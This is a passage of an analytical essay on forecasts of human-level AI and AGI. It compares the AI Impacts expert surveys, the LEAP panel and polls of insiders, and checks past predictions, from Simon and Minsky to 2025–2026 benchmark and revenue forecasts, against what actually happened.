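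A simple explanation for the 69-year gap is that most respondents had no settled date in mind and based their answers on whatever the question made them think of. The two answers could still be consistent if a job is more than a collection of tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, think much of the difficulty of a job lies in the ill-defined work between tasks. But 69 years is a lot to attribute to that work, especially since the HLMI definition covers *every* task. If the simple explanation is right, the survey is decent evidence that researchers considered human-level AI a real possibility within decades, but it gives little reason to favor 2047 over 2040 or 2070.

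The public has mostly heard the earlier date, which is the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Adamczewski found that people report it far more often than the date for full automation.

### What a different analysis does to the dates

Adamczewski combined the two questions into one forecast and took the median of the respondents' curves instead of the mean. The table shows when each analysis of the 2023 answers reaches a given probability.

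| Analysis | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations together, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's rerun gives 2110 for occupations, slightly earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.)

The choice between mean and median matters because opinions are lopsided. Suppose three people give a milestone a 2%, 10% and 90% chance by some year. The mean is 34%, which is far from what any of them believes, while the median is 10%, which doesn't reflect the third person's confidence. A few optimists raise the mean for early years, and a few extreme sceptics lower it for later years, which is why the mean for occupations doesn't reach 80% until 2843. For 2080 and 2100, the answers about occupations cluster near 0% and 100%, so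 any single figure misrepresents most respondents.

The gamma curve matters much less, though it can badly distort an individual's answer. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't pass through every set of three points. One respondent gave 90% at 150 years, but the fitted curve's value there was 99.98%. When Adamczewski used curves that match all three points exactly, the combined result hardly changed.

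The 2073 date is not a correction of 2047, because Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that combining the two questions is an improvement and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. Averaging two answers that can't both be right is also odd, since few respondents to either question may believe the result. The recommendation to report the spread is more useful. In the combined analysis, a quarter of the experts gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

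AI Impacts intends to use Adamczewski's code for later surveys. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 survey and describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought". A date from that survey can be compared with 2047 only if it answers the same question and was averaged in the same way.

### Who chooses to answer

The survey's response rate was 15%, so the researchers who didn't respond could hold quite different views. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argues that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

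AI Impacts has a fairly good reply to the concern that enthusiasts were more likely to take its survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", participants were paid, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts can't have dominated the sample. The 15% response rate is also respectable for a survey this large, and a similar survey of AI researchers got 4%.

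Most of this defence, though, concerns the survey's questions about human extinction rather than its questions about dates. The clearest evidence on dates suggests a small bias towards later ones. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, but they were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the opposite worry, that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their own field. That bias would remain even if everyone responded, because it comes from who enters the profession.

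### Whether researchers are experts on dates

Grace and colleagues say that the AI researchers they surveyed are not experts in forecasting and may know little about the economic and political factors that affect the pace of AI development. AI Impacts also sees little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable. It argues that they are still worth collecting because governments have to act on some guess about the future, and thousands of fairly well-informed guesses are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

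One of the survey's results is a reason to be cautious about researchers' intuitions. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often chose computer and mathematical work, ahead of science, health care and management, perhaps because people tend to see the difficulties of their own work more clearly than those of other people's. Programming turned out to be one of the first professions that AI changed on a large scale.

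"Superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, might do better because they have practice with probabilities that most AI researchers lack. But most of the questions they forecast resolve within months or a few years. Nobody has a record of forecasting technology thirty years ahead, so their skill may not carry over.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute asks both groups. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month, along with members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about AGI. To count, an AI system had to be on sale and meet two conditions:

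- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

LEAP's definition of AGI is strict. Google DeepMind's "Expert AGI" requires 90th-percentile performance only on most tasks, whereas a system that fell short in a single profession would fail LEAP's definition.

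The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense would exist before 2100, in the judgment of most of the panel. The institute then asked *when*, assuming that it does happen. The median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Someone who quotes 2050 as the experts' median date has left out the assumption. To remove it, multiply each figure by the 80% chance that AGI arrives at all:

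| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 50/80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057 or 2058. This is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, and people who doubt that AGI will ever arrive may also give later dates.

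Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a conditional median of 2047, three years earlier than the experts' median. Knowledge of AI and skill at forecasting made little difference to the typical answer on this question.

The panel's dates are hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts survey. LEAP's definition is easier to meet than HLMI because it leaves out physical work, lets AI fall short on a tenth of the tasks in each job, and allows it to cost five times as much as a person. LEAP's date should therefore be earlier, especially since the panel had seen more than two further years of rapid progress. Yet its experts gave about a 40% chance by 2050, whereas the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. LEAP does require a product on sale, and the HLMI question assumed that nothing seriously disrupts science, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap.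 The panel also includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect a longer wait than computer scientists do. The panel looks optimistic only when compared with the survey's other date, 2116 for the automation of every occupation.

The panel was cautious partly because it expected slow progress in the next few years. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. METR's trend at the time implied late 2026 or early 2027. Trusting that trend is a reason to expect AGI sooner than the panel does, though an AI could pass this milestone and still be far from outperforming professionals in every office job.

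The experts also expected AI to have large effects before most of them expected AGI. The institute asked them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average they gave a 35% chance that it would be at least a "technology of the millennium", comparable to agriculture, which is higher than the 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a mean and the second comes from medians. But many panellists evidently think AI could transform society without beating the best professionals at everything.

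### Predicting the panel's own opinion

LEAP's AGI question is unusual because panelists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, rather than when it will exist.

In an earlier question of this type, the institute asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose a "rapid" scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. In that scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. When the institute announced the panel's first results in November 2025, *Introducing LEAP* described the average answer, 23%, as the chance that the average expert gave to "rapid" progress by 2030. A reader objected that the answers weren't probabilities, and the institute changed the wording of its report.

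The objection was right, because two panellists could both answer 23% while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. One might think there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that the whole panel will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. The other might be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway.

The eighth wave avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability of a definite event, a majority verdict. A vote is also practical, because nobody is likely to test an AI system in every non-physical occupation. But the verdict can come years after AI meets the definition. A panellist who expects AI to meet it in 2035, but doubts that most colleagues will admit this before 2042, should answer LEAP's question with 2042. Informed people can disagree for a long time about whether a system is AGI, as they have over GPT-6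 Astra, so the panel's dates are probably somewhat later than its members' own dates for the technology. The panel's dates could instead be too early if a future panel forgets the strict definition and votes on the everyday meaning of "AGI".

### How much depends on who is asked

People closer to the leading companies expect faster progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Most expected AI to develop gradually from an assistant into an autonomous AI developer, but they disagreed about when. The academics doubted explosive growth more than the company researchers did.

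A poll from Anthropic found a much wider gap between insiders and the public. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of the company's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff think AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of American workers think the same about their own jobs. The staff's expectations are worth taking seriously because they see new models early and use them constantly. But they also chose to join a company that expects powerful AI soon. Many of them write software, which AI does unusually well, so the gap in expectations about their own jobs may partly reflect a real difference between the jobs.

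Officials' expectations seem closer to the companies' than to LEAP's. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, one of the people who ran the survey says most respondents expect "AGI-like systems" within a few years and superintelligence soon after. "AGI-like" is a looser term than any used in LEAP or the AI Impacts surveys, and 111 people is a small sample.

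Even within a single panel, experts disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the report on LEAP's first results, attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and half to each expert's own uncertainty. The median forecast gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less.

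### Polls from before autumn 2026

LEAP's AGI survey closed four months before an AI system solved one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. The survey also predates GPT-6 Astra and METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at twice the historical rate. Judging by their titles, LEAP's next two waves, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered other subjects. The AI Impacts surveys are older still. Anthropic published its poll in October 2026, but the question about Nobel-level discoveries isn't about AGI.

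If the same people were surveyed today, they would probably give earlier dates, but past reactions to AI progress are too uneven to say whether by two years or by twenty. Surveys have pointed to the middle of the century for more than a decade, although their definitions differ. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an expert poll first published in short form in 2014, found a median of about 2040–2050 for high-level machine intelligence, with a 90% chance by 2075. The events of 2022 and 2023 moved the AI Impacts date by 13 years. LEAP's experts reacted less strongly to the progress between summer 2025 and spring 2026, raising their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on Silver's ten-point scale.

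## How well past forecasts did

People have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed. Several pioneers chose dates that were decades too early, but most forecasters in 2025 underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

### The first predictions

In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived*, 2020). He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics admired. According to *The Optimists When AI Was Going to Solve Everything*, he also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem by then. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's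 deadline.

Simon's best-known forecast was that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Communications of the ACM dates it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their sources, dates it to 1960. Muehlhauser also points out that Simon expected people to keep many jobs, such as face-to-face services, in which machines would have less of an advantage. Simon's economic forecast was therefore milder than the quotation suggests, but his technical forecast was still wrong.

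Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines. A 1970 Life magazine article quoted him as predicting that within three to eight years a machine would have average human intelligence and be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. Minsky denied saying this, and the article contained other errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald", so it is poor evidence of what he believed.

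I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his first guess.

The famous failed forecasts are a biased sample of what early researchers thought, because people remember and repeat the boldest predictions. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022, according to AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism*.

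### Whether AI is always twenty years away

A common joke is that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this claim in *How We're Predicting AI*, using 95 predictions made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint if someone had given a range. About a third put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, more than in any other period of that length.

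Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that they misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Some people, including Good, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

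Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field and counted those that placed AI 10 to 25 years ahead. They made up 54% of predictions by AGI researchers, 27% of those by other AI researchers and 36% of all predictions. The joke therefore describes a real tendency, especially among AGI researchers, but most predictions fall outside that range.

There is little support for another popular theory, that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the same collection, shows almost no correlation between forecasters' ages and how many years away they predicted AI to be.

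In the cleaned data, people predicted AI about as many years ahead after 2000 as before. This is worrying because the wait should shrink if forecasters are converging on a fixed date. But it is a weak test, since most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other. Public statements also gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people gave in surveys, perhaps because people who expect AI soon are more eager to say so publicly.

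Armstrong and Sotala had good reason, apart from their data, to expect poor forecasts. Experts develop good judgment when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody gets that feedback when predicting the arrival of human-level AI. People who forecast next year's AI test scores do get it.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered AI Digest's forecasting survey. Most were fairly new to the field, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI compared their forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

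| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
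| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks, apart from Cybench. Some also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained the answer, close to the ideal of 80%, but for revenue only 58% did.

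The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast involved some luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Guesses made before the announcement were too low and those made afterwards were somewhat too high, so the errors largely cancelled out.

### Todd's eighteen months

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by Todd and others with events up to October 2026. Todd made some of his forecasts as a member of the LEAP panel.

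| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
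| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: nothing large yet | Nothing large yet |

Todd's mathematics and coding forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. He was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so anyone who expects the same number of extra points each year will guess too low. His revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

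According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. He suggests that when a leader said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to eighteen months.

This ranking may not last. Progress sped up during the period Todd examined, so everyone who had expected a slower trend was wrong, and those who always predict rapid progress looked more accurate than they otherwise would have. Researchers have done better in other periods. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones from AI Impacts' 2016 survey about six years later and judged the experts' overall forecast "just right".

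### The mathematics that came 28 years early

The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than a thousand published AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was about 2054. OpenAI's system solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, with a proof that has passed a computer check. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

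LEAP's experts came closer in 2025, when they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. An event in 2026 is consistent with that forecast, but 60% spread evenly over fifteen years is only 4 percentage points a year. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, a forecast he now calls "woefully off".

In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind and a group of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the Millennium problems. LEAP panellists who gave high forecasts often cited this statement, while those who gave low ones tended to ignore it or dismiss it as corporate talk. A different company solved the Navier–Stokes problem twenty months later. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure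 fantasy".

Todd made two mistakes that others probably shared. He didn't expect AI to master FrontierMath so soon, and he thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala had warned in 2012 that nobody is good at predicting insights, and that mathematicians seldom try to predict when a major problem will be solved. They meant this as a reason for wider uncertainty, and progress could also have been slower than expected.

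AI progress was less dramatic in work that a computer can't check. *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year review of one forecaster's predictions, reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but that none could yet turn a one-paragraph request into a ten-hour text adventure as good as one of the forecaster's favourites.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

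Kokotajlo's group made specific predictions in *AI 2027* so that they could later compare the pace of real events with the story's. At 75% of the story's pace, for example, an event it places 12 months after publication takes 16 months. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, from early 2026, estimated the pace at about 65%. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70–90%.

The group dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, which may partly explain the increase. The score also depends on the method of averaging. The first review gave about 65% when each category counted equally, but 75% or 84% when each prediction counted equally.

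*AI 2027* underestimated revenue growth. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. It also expected politics and public opinion to change faster than they did. China had apparently not merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and public concern about AI had not changed in the survey the group used to track it. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts overall. But so far the group has graded only the build-up, not the intelligence explosion that the story places in 2027.

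### Leaders who missed their own deadlines

Company leaders look much worse when judged by what they said. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions. Five had come due by September 2026, and the only one that had come true was Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

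Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. The best models that December failed at nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so he was wrong. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he also said during 2025 that superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". It had not arrived by early December 2026.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* doubted that the first claim was true even of Anthropic alone, a generous reading. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October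 2026). The first prediction thus came true a year late at Anthropic, which uses AI far more than most companies.

Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". A year later, Newport concluded in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that they had not. By late 2026 the prediction had come true at AI companies, where agents wrote most of the code and did a growing share of the research, but not yet at most other businesses.

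### How both records can be right

Todd's favourable verdict on company leaders is compatible with the Ledger's harsh one, because the Ledger checks whether predictions met their deadlines and Todd looks at how far off they were. A prediction that comes true a year late has missed its deadline, but a year is a small error next to the 28 years by which the median researcher misjudged mathematics. Someone who believed Amodei about code at Anthropic would have been wrong in September 2025 but better prepared for 2026 than someone who dismissed him.

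The leaders were also most accurate on coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Musk's prediction covered every human ability, so one persistent weakness was enough to make it false.

Todd's rule amounts to multiplying the wait a leader predicts by one to three. Applied to Amodei's forecast of "powerful AI" within one to two years of January 2026, it gives a range of early 2027 to early 2032. For OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, announced in October 2025, it gives March 2028 to January 2033. But Todd based the rule on predictions about the next few months, and nobody has tested it on forecasts years ahead.

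### What the record says about AGI dates

Accuracy on one-year benchmark forecasts is weak evidence of who is right about AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmark questions than people who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be chance. People can agree on next year's scores and disagree about what they mean, as Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil do.

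Errors also grow over longer periods. According to a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, an earlier forecasting model by Ajeya Cotra predicted spending on AI and the price of computing power quite well. But the forecast failed because Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes algorithms about 4 times as efficient and the second 243 times.

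Forecasters also can't learn from a prediction whose milestone is too vague to score. Alan Turing made an unusually clear prediction that by 2000 a machine would fool about 30% of judges in a short conversation. GPT-4 passed that mark in 2023, so he was about 23 years too early. Nobody can calculate the error in a forecast of "AGI" while people still disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra qualifies.

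The recent record is nevertheless a reason to move some dates earlier. For instance, LEAP's 2030 date for eight-hour software tasks resembles other forecasts that underestimated how quickly AI abilities would improve. It is unclear how far to move the dates, because the biggest surprises came in mathematics and coding, and AGI also requires abilities that have improved more slowly.

The same correction doesn't apply to forecasts of AI's effects on the economy. Forecasters underestimated what AI companies would earn, but those who expected little change in GDP or employment by now were right. In an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, analysed by Open Philanthropy, participants underestimated progress on benchmarks and, if anything, overestimated economic indicators. The case for expecting AGI sooner than the surveys suggest is therefore stronger if AGI is defined by what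 a machine can do than if it is defined by how much it changes the economy.
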